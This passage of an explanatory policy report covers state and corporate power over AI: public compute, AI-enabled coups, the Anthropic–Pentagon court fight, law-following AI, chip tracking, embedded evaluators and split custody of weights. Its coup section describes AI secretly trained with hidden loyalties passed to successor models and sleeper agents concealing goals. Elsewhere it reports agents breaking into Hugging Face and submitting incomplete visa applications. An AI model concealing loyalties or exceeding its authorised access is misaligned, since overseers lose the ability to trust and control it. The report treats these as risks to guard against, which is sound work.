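This is about 13 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run with a known total, and about an eightieth of that used for Grok 4. The model's developers found it roughly level on general language tests with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had published more than a year earlier.

The team published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. Another university with enough chips could therefore repeat the work or train a successor, even if the Swiss stopped. Users of Llama or Qwen can't do that. Being able to reconstruct the data may matter more than a higher score to a hospital or court that has to know what its model was trained on.

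### What a public computer makes a country independent of

Switzerland trained Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Isambard-AI also uses Nvidia chips. The American pilot relies partly on gifts from companies whose power it might be expected to check, including $30 million worth from Nvidia and $20 million worth from Microsoft. Money spent on public computing therefore goes largely to the same suppliers.

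The American government also has some control over the supply of chips. In January 2025 it announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and Switzerland was not among the 18 close partners it exempted. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect. AI Central reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, so Nvidia is not the only option. But a European government that bought Huawei chips would depend on China instead.

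Owning a machine still gives a government more independence than renting one from a cloud company. Nvidia can't easily take back a machine that is already installed, and no cloud company has a say in who uses it. But the government depends on Nvidia again every five years or so, when the chips need replacing and Nvidia can refuse to sell the next machine.

Public computers are also far better suited to running frontier-sized models than to training them. At 14 chips per copy, Isambard-AI could run

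5,448 ÷ 14 ≈ 389 copies

of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. A government could use them to offer schools, courts and small companies a capable model that no foreign supplier could switch off. For now it would probably have to download that model from Moonshot, Z.ai or Amazon, and hope that they publish the next one.

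## AI held by the state and the checks on government

A government that runs capable models on its own computers may depend less on outside suppliers and on its own employees. Courts, legislatures and elections restrain a government partly because it needs officials, soldiers and police to carry out its orders, and some of them will refuse illegal ones.

### Why rulers need people to obey

Judges and legislators command no troops, so they rely on others to enforce their decisions. A court order to release a prisoner works only if jailers open the cell, and an election removes a president only if soldiers and police obey the successor. A ruler who wants to ignore the court or the vote needs these people on his side. They can refuse his orders, carry them out slowly, or report them to someone who can intervene.

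In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the chamber and that he had not complied. Within three hours, 190 legislators had voted to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later. The commanders' refusal to follow orders gave the legislature time to act, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that it probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

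A simple model shows why the number of people matters. If an order needs *n* people, and each would independently refuse or report it with probability *p*, then

chance that nobody refuses or reports = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an order needs 40 officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 5% probability of refusing, the probability that nobody refuses is about 13%. With three officials it is 86%. In practice officials influence one another, so one open refusal can encourage many more, and fear can make everyone comply. Officials have carried out many terrible orders, and their willingness to refuse has often failed as a check when people needed it most. But an automated agency may have no such check.

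### One unlawful order in two agencies

Suppose an interior minister wants to stop a lawful demonstration. He orders his ministry to freeze the organisers' bank accounts and detain them the night before.

| Step | Agency staffed by people | Automated agency | Check that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A ministry lawyer has to approve the order and can object in writing | A model drafts a justification on request | Refusal, and a written warning that a court could later read |
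| List of names | Analysts search phone and camera records, and any of them can warn a journalist | Software combines the records in minutes | Discovery before the arrests |
| Passing on the order | A regional commander can demand it in writing or wait until morning | Software sends it to every district at once | Delay |
| Bank accounts | Bank staff can ask to see a court order | The ministry's program instructs the bank's program | Refusal |
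| Arrests | Officers who know the case can fail to find anyone at home | Officers still go, but see only a name, an address and a false charge | Informed refusal |
| Investigation afterwards | Dozens of people can testify | The ministry holds the only logs | Punishment |

Automation first helps a government with orders that it can carry out by computer, such as freezing an account, cancelling a passport or starting a tax audit. With today's technology, the government still needs officers for orders that require going to someone's door.

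The checks disappear because the ministry removes the people, but it could keep some people involved, for example by requiring a judge's approval before any account is frozen. Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they reason in writing and create records automatically. Those records only help if someone outside the ministry can read them.

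### Sudden seizure

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. It identifies three risks that could reinforce one another.

A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but could have AI staff trained to obey. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival state buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The head of state may have wanted obedient robots for ordinary military reasons and thought of a coup only later.

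**Hidden loyalties.** A company's chief executive could replace the staff with AI systems and tell those systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until a military bought a system that passed all the security tests but was still loyal to him. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

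A few executives or officials could have the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else had much weaker systems. They might not need to control a whole army to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

A mild form of exclusive access already exists. According to Forethought, an executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The lead is short, but the government gets it again with each new model.

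That rulers have always relied on other people is an observation about history. The rest of the argument depends on forecasts:

- AI will surpass top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power.
- Companies will be able to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030.
- Robots will become cheap enough to replace soldiers. The authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.
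- Governments and militaries will hand over important work before they have adequate safeguards.

The forecast about hacking has looked more plausible since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. There is much less evidence for the forecast about soldiers. A plotter without robots or autonomous weapons still needs troops.

Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup would remain serious even with several developers of similarly strong models, because a head of state can demand loyal systems from all of them. Defenders could also use AI against a coup if several developers had such models, and Davidson and colleagues agree that a single dominant project would be far more dangerous. They also acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power.

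### Slow erosion

A government can also use AI to weaken the checks on its power without a coup. Elections still take place and courts stay open, but the opposition finds it harder to organise, faces more prosecutions and reaches fewer voters. This requires much less advanced AI than a coup would, and there is already some evidence of it happening through surveillance.

#### Surveillance

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues studied facial recognition and protest in China. They combined records of local government purchases with a database of protests and other unrest reported in the news, mostly from the second half of the 2010s. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition technology.

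It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because police buy more where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but doesn't depend on police budgets. Where the police had bought more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more software, including for commercial customers, so government spending on repression helped pay for innovation.

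This is good evidence that surveillance technology helped an authoritarian government contain protest, but it has limits. If local media stop reporting protests, the data look the same as if people had stopped protesting. Areas that bought more cameras may also have tightened control in other ways. The technology predates today's chatbots and agents, and the study is not evidence of how a democracy with independent courts would use it. Despite facial recognition, people demonstrated against Covid restrictions in many Chinese cities in November 2022, and the police tracked down participants afterwards.

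#### Selective enforcement

Most people have broken some rule on taxes, permits or benefits, and escape punishment because officials don't have time to look. Suppose an official needs two hours to search one person's file for violations. A million files would take two million hours, or about 1,000 officials working for a year. If a model reads 50,000 tokens per file at $1 per million tokens (a price assumed for illustration), the same search costs

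1 million files × 50,000 tokens × $1 per million tokens = $50,000

A government could run this search on its opponents and leave its supporters alone. Each prosecution might be legally sound, so a judge who saw one case at a time would find nothing wrong. In the United States, a defendant who claims selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors did not prosecute similar people before a court will let him see their files, but he would need the government's own records to produce that evidence.

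#### Control of information

Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often avoid subjects such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A US executive order appears to do the opposite, requiring the AI systems the government uses to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought welcomes both US requirements and wants Congress to put them into law. But if the executive branch alone judges what is neutral, it could use the rule to favour suppliers whose models reflect its views. Estimates of how much AI-written information changes votes are still mostly forecasts.

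### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the conflict that began with this contract, the sharpest so far over government use of AI.

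In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that an "any lawful use" clause be added to all of the department's AI contracts.

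On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Letters that Anthropic received on 4 March formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws that Congress had written to keep saboteurs and spies out of government systems.

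Anthropic's limits were much weaker than the reaction suggested, because they existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model it had delivered. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

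| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The department reasonably feared that Claude might refuse military tasks |
| Practical effect | Agencies may not enforce the president's ban, and contractors may do other business with Anthropic | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

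In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government had also undermined its own case. The day after the department completed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had justified it, wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court in Washington didn't dispute her conclusions, but it held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Civil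 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she found that Anthropic did meet the definition, but the summary almost certainly omits a "not".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant a rehearing. Until the full court changes the result, Anthropic can sell to most of the government but not to the Defense Department.

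The judges also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it and that the department tests each new model before use. The majority in Washington looked at training, where Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse. Both descriptions are accurate. The disagreement matters for any proposal to build legal limits into a model, because the Washington ruling lets the department exclude a supplier for doing so.

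### The case for state control

Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic itself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Another company might use the same power to obstruct a government whose politics it disliked.

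There was also the practical objection that a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticised Lin for giving too little weight to this kind of uncertainty, but agreed that the words "national security" must not end judicial review.

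The state also needs experts who work with these models every day. Without that experience, officials have to rely on what developers tell them. The UK's AI Security Institute can measure how well a model hacks because its staff run the tests themselves.

These are strong arguments against giving a company a veto over military operations, but they don't justify leaving every decision to the executive. Voters also elect Congress, which could have written Anthropic's two limits, or looser ones, into law. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is so, a law setting those limits would have prevented little that the department wanted to do.

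A limit to "lawful" uses is also less reliable than it sounds, because American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers that they would often need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A model could combine millions of such records into a picture of each person's life without obviously breaking the law. This supports Amodei's point that surveillance law is outdated, but it is a reason for Congress to change the law. A supplier's contract is a poor substitute because the department could go to another vendor, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns.

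### Buyer, regulator, shareholder and operator

The American government is now, to some degree, a buyer, regulator, shareholder and operator of AI, and these roles can conflict. As a buyer, it wants AI that is cheap, capable and obedient. As a regulator, it should be willing to delay the same product or fine its maker. As a shareholder, it gains when that company earns more, including from government contracts. As an operator, it needs outsiders to watch it. Its largest shareholdings are in companies such as Intel that make chips rather than models, but the Sanders bill would extend public ownership to the model developers.

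Each of the government's roles gives it influence in the others. A developer that hopes for a large defence contract has a reason not to criticise the regulator, and one under investigation has a reason to offer the military better terms. Lin's order describes evidence that the measures against Anthropic had discouraged others from speaking. Developers also have some influence if the government needs their models. In April 2026, while the government was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic, the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use the company's Mythos model.

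Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", which uses his preferred name for AI, on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Michael, who wrote the Anthropic memo. They report to Trump and his chief of staff and have 120 days to assess the risks and recommend a role for government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Their report is therefore due around 1 February 2027.

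The Force has no regulatory powers, but it could lead to more oversight of companies. Clayton said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing. Mandatory reports would fill a gap left by the voluntary White House accord.

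Nothing comparable is planned for the government's own use of AI. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that use the models, Michael helps decide which ones the military buys, and Ferguson's agency is investigating the companies that make them. Coordination among them is sensible when an AI agent attacks a hospital, but it also makes it easier for the White House to reward or punish a developer through several agencies at once.

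The Justice Department has set up its own task force as a contact point for Clayton's group. The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This notice can prevent two offices from pursuing the same case, but it also lets political appointees learn of a sensitive case early enough to stop it.

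### Rules, records and outside auditors

Forethought proposes safeguards for the areas where only governments have power, such as the military, intelligence and policing. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons exist only in a departmental directive, which the department can withdraw at any time. Forethought wants Congress to pass a law instead. Such a law could limit how much autonomous force one person may command, require several people to authorise its use, or confine weapons to certain areas by technical means. Davidson and colleagues add that the military should buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI can't compromise all of the military's systems.

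Congress could realistically do this through the defence authorisation bill it passes every year, to which legislators can add provisions that would fail as separate bills. In January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of that year's bill. The incoming Democratic majorities also have a reason to examine a Republican administration's use of AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the companies' dealings with Trump as well.

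Legislators can supervise the government's use of AI only if they can find out about it. Forethought proposes requiring agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a special court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to inspect secret systems, and intelligence employees could more easily take concerns to Congress.

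Auditors can't read every log. If they check a random fraction *f* of all actions, and *k* of those actions are unlawful, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Randomly checking 1% of actions gives an 87% chance of detecting a campaign of 200 unlawful audits, but only a 5% chance of detecting five unlawful orders. Random checks are more useful against slow erosion than against a coup, where a handful of orders may be decisive and a check next month comes too late. When given such orders, a system has to alert someone outside the chain of command immediately or wait for a second person's approval.

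The formula works only if the logs are complete and an auditor can recognise an unlawful act. Selective enforcement is hard to recognise because each action looks lawful, so auditors would have to compare the people the agency searched with those it left alone. The logs cannot be relied on to be complete if the agency can switch logging off, so the outside body should receive its copy as the system runs, not on request.

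Congress and the courts also need their own AI to analyse so many records. Forethought suggests training, tools built for legislators and judges, and technical fellowships. It also wants Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. These measures are cheap and don't require the executive to give up any power, so they are probably the easiest to adopt. But they would achieve little if agencies could still refuse to hand over classified records.

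Forethought acknowledges that some rules could slow the government's adoption of AI and help foreign rivals. That is a serious drawback for weapons that have to react in seconds. But keeping a log takes very little time, and an agency that freezes bank accounts can usually wait an hour for a judge.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Logs and audits work mostly after the event. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) want AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the person in charge orders it. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever they serve, and consider the case for law-following especially strong for agents that do government work, because these might replace officials who would have refused illegal orders.

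In the demonstration example, a law-following model would refuse to invent a legal basis for detaining the organisers. The minister would then need a human lawyer, which would restore one of the lost checks. The model's refusal would also be more predictable than a frightened official's, since every copy should react the same way. But if the model has misread the law or someone has tampered with the model, every copy will make the same mistake.

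#### The cost of false alarms

Refusals are only useful if they are rarely wrong. Suppose an agency gives its systems a million orders a year and 100 of them are unlawful. A model catches 95% of those but also refuses 1% of the lawful orders. It then refuses 95 unlawful orders and 9,999 lawful ones, so the share of its refusals that are correct is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Staff would soon get used to overriding it, and would override the 95 as well. A narrower rule works better. American military law presumes that orders are lawful but requires soldiers to refuse one that any person of ordinary sense would know to be illegal. A model could follow the same standard, sending doubtful cases to a judge or an independent lawyer and waiting for an answer.

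#### Who decides what is lawful

The hardest question is whose reading of the law the model should follow.

- **The executive's lawyers** know the agency's work, but they answer to the people who give the orders. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding, and the department later withdrew their opinion. A model that followed such opinions would have assisted.
- **The developer** can train its own reading into the model. That gives a private company the influence over government that Hegseth objected to, and after the ruling in Washington it could cost the company its defence business.
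- **The model itself** could predict what a court would decide. This works for settled law and poorly for new questions, which are common when a government tests its limits.
- **A court** has the best claim to decide but is slow. The special court that approves intelligence surveillance can act quickly in secret, but it usually hears only the government's side and has rejected few requests.

A workable arrangement would probably let Congress list the clearest prohibitions, such as using force against the legislature or ignoring a final court order. Judges would settle disputes about them, and developers would train and test models to follow the list. Suppliers would then be carrying out the law, which would answer much of the department's objection to limits chosen by a company. Forethought leaves open which laws a model should follow and how it should recognise a violation. A narrow list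 avoids some of that difficulty but would not cover most selective enforcement.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee that the model in use is the one Congress approved. A government that holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, as hackers do with open models. Someone outside the executive would need to verify which version is running, or hold part of the weights, so that no one in the executive could change the model alone.

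## Combining legal rules with technical design

A law can forbid a company or government agency to change a model in secret, but enforcing it requires someone outside to be able to find out whether they did. Several proposals therefore combine a legal duty with a technical design that makes breaches easier to detect or harder to commit. Most of these proposals depend on AI running in large clusters, which decentralised training is meant to make unnecessary.

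### Why dispersal makes regulation harder

Compute governance relies on large sites that are easy to find and have few owners. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that sellers can withhold chips and inspectors can count operations, neither of which works for data or algorithms. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a way for networks of smaller actors to train models, describes decentralised training as a direct attack on this concentration of compute. The better such methods work, the less a regulator can achieve by watching large clusters.

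Dispersed training can fall outside rules that apply only above a certain size. Kryś and colleagues also worry about how to shut down a dangerous model. Publishing a model's weights makes a shutdown harder but not impossible, because serving a large model to many users still requires specialised chips, and an authority can order the owner of those chips to stop. A network that also ran the model on its participants' machines would remove this option.

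Kryś and colleagues suggest judging a decentralised training network by how much risk it adds to what already exists. If decentralised models stay far behind the frontier and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene. They don't conclude that governments should suppress these networks. Besides spreading power, decentralised training could use private data, such as car telemetry, while the data stays with its owners.

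For now, the conflict is mild, because decentralised runs remain far smaller than frontier ones and slower links don't reduce the number of chips a model needs. A government can supervise frontier training by monitoring the largest clusters and leave small networks alone. If those networks became able to train frontier models, the government would have to choose between tolerating unsupervised frontier models and monitoring individual chips, including those in people's homes.

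### Registering clusters and reporting training runs

Under a registration law, the owner of a large cluster tells an authority where it is and who uses it, and a developer reports any training run above a compute threshold. The EU and California already apply compute thresholds to models. The United States briefly had a reporting rule for clusters too, under an executive order of October 2023. It covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal links. At an H100's 8-bit maximum, that is

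10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 chips

New Carlisle had about six times that capacity at the end of 2025. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still takes it as a sign that governments can run such a scheme, although nobody had tested the reports against a company that wanted to mislead.

As with a token tax, an authority could rely on records that cloud companies already keep. Ansari describes a proposal in which the cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for data centres, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to

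10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4.6 million H100-hours

so a warning at half the threshold would come at 2.3 million. Electricity meters offer a cross-check, but they can't distinguish training from, say, a climate simulation. In one set of tests, software that looked at power use and network traffic recognised AI training 95% of the time. Nobody in those tests was trying to fool it.

Registration lets an authority see large training runs, but the authority can't refuse one unless legislators also require a licence. Its information is also incomplete. Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on figures that companies reported themselves. A cloud company's records can contradict a customer's false report, but Google trains on its own chips, so no outside supplier has records to check its reports against. When a developer rents from several cloud companies, the authority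 needs records from all of them to work out the total computing power used, so Transformer suggests a government programme for sharing those records.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Ansari puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, so a threshold set to catch only the largest training run would be about 256 times too low for that purpose after four years, or eight doublings. Raising the threshold regularly solves that problem, but better training methods also let developers build the same capabilities with less compute, and a higher threshold would miss those models.

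### Chips that report where they are

American export rules restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by shipping chips through other countries. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and supplied about a tenth of the country's training capacity. Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant.

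The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that gives the department up to a year. The department could choose inspections, sworn statements from companies, or chips that send a signal. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), signals are the hardest of these to evade, and a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly points out that the bill only requires inspections to be "periodic", and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

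Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from the time that messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km per second

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network could have caused the delay. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer in its place.

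Nvidia originally planned to offer this as an option for customers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. At the end of November, however, it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are.

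The bill's prospects have also improved. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to* that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act would do little about concentrated power, however. It covers exported chips, so it wouldn't apply to the US clusters where American companies train their models, or to machines the American government uses at home. A location signal doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, and nobody could use it to switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

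#### Chips that report what they do

Regulators could learn more from chips that prove how much training they have done. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. One alternative puts a guard processor in a sealed case next to the chip. Another spreads thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each of which stops working when a paid-up or authorised allowance runs out. With 10,000 locks of up to 40,000 transistors each, the locks would take up at most

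(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

of an H100's transistors. So there is plenty of room for them, but Ansari found no working prototype. An estimate he cites gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work started in early 2027, governments could rely on such metering some time between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then chip production may have spread to more countries and companies, which would make a common standard harder to impose.

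### Evaluators who work inside the company

Metering can show that a developer trained a very large model, but not whether the model deceives people. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also won't reveal whether the developer's own monitoring is poor. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain work from this argument, but the summer's break-ins support it.

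In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had received employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-member team has company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff can talk to the team much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

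OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. Apollo's team of six has four months. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

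Evaluators also need employees who dare to speak to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, but two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

#### Independence

Embedded evaluators can see a great deal, but they can't stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators place in large banks. Those examiners work for the state and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to continue their arrangements with evaluators.

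Money can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and also runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Few experienced evaluators are available. METR, which is now working at Anthropic and OpenAI, also assessed the internal use of AI agents at both companies and at Google and Meta in early 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A problem that METR doesn't know how to look for could therefore go unnoticed at all four developers.

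The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and undergo independent audits, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke their licences for poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this licensing approach, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways of making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

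If verifiers compete and developers can choose and pay their own, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Legislators could avoid this by collecting a fee from every large developer and letting a public body assign the verifiers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the*, reports that the sponsors hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, before the old Congress ends.

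### Split custody of the weights

Evaluators can warn about a dangerous use of a model, but *split custody* would let outsiders prevent it. The law would name several holders and require a minimum number of them to agree before anyone uses, changes or moves the weights.

The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and three of five holders must agree. The developer picks a curve that passes through 7 at *x* = 0, such as

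y = 7 + 2x + x²

and gives each holder one point on it. At *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key. Two points fit countless curves of this kind, so two holders learn nothing. Real systems work the same way with enormous numbers. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, protects the backup of its most important key with a similar 5-of-7 rule.

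If each holder would independently abuse a share with probability 0.1, the chance that at least three of the five do so is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

That is less than a tenth of the risk with a single holder. But this holds only if the holders act independently. If one executive appoints all five and they do as he says, the probability of abuse is the probability that he wants it, or 0.1. Covenant AI's founder made this complaint about Bittensor's three keyholders. If the executive controls only two of the five, the risk is about 0.028, more than three times the risk with five independent holders.

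The rule can also block legitimate use, such as an urgent security fix, if three holders refuse or can't be reached. The table assumes that each holder is unavailable or unreasonable one time in ten.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of abuse | Chance of blocking a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

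The holders could approve a version of the model once, and secure hardware would then run only that version, since requiring three signatures for every customer question would be impractical. They would vote again if someone wanted to retrain the model or copy it to another site. This requirement could also keep a government from retraining a law-following model to obey illegal orders.

Secure hardware is the weak point, because a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. If the chip's protection fails, whoever operates the machine can copy the weights. Splitting the key also doesn't restrict copies made earlier, including those the developer used in training. No frontier developer appears to have adopted such a rule.

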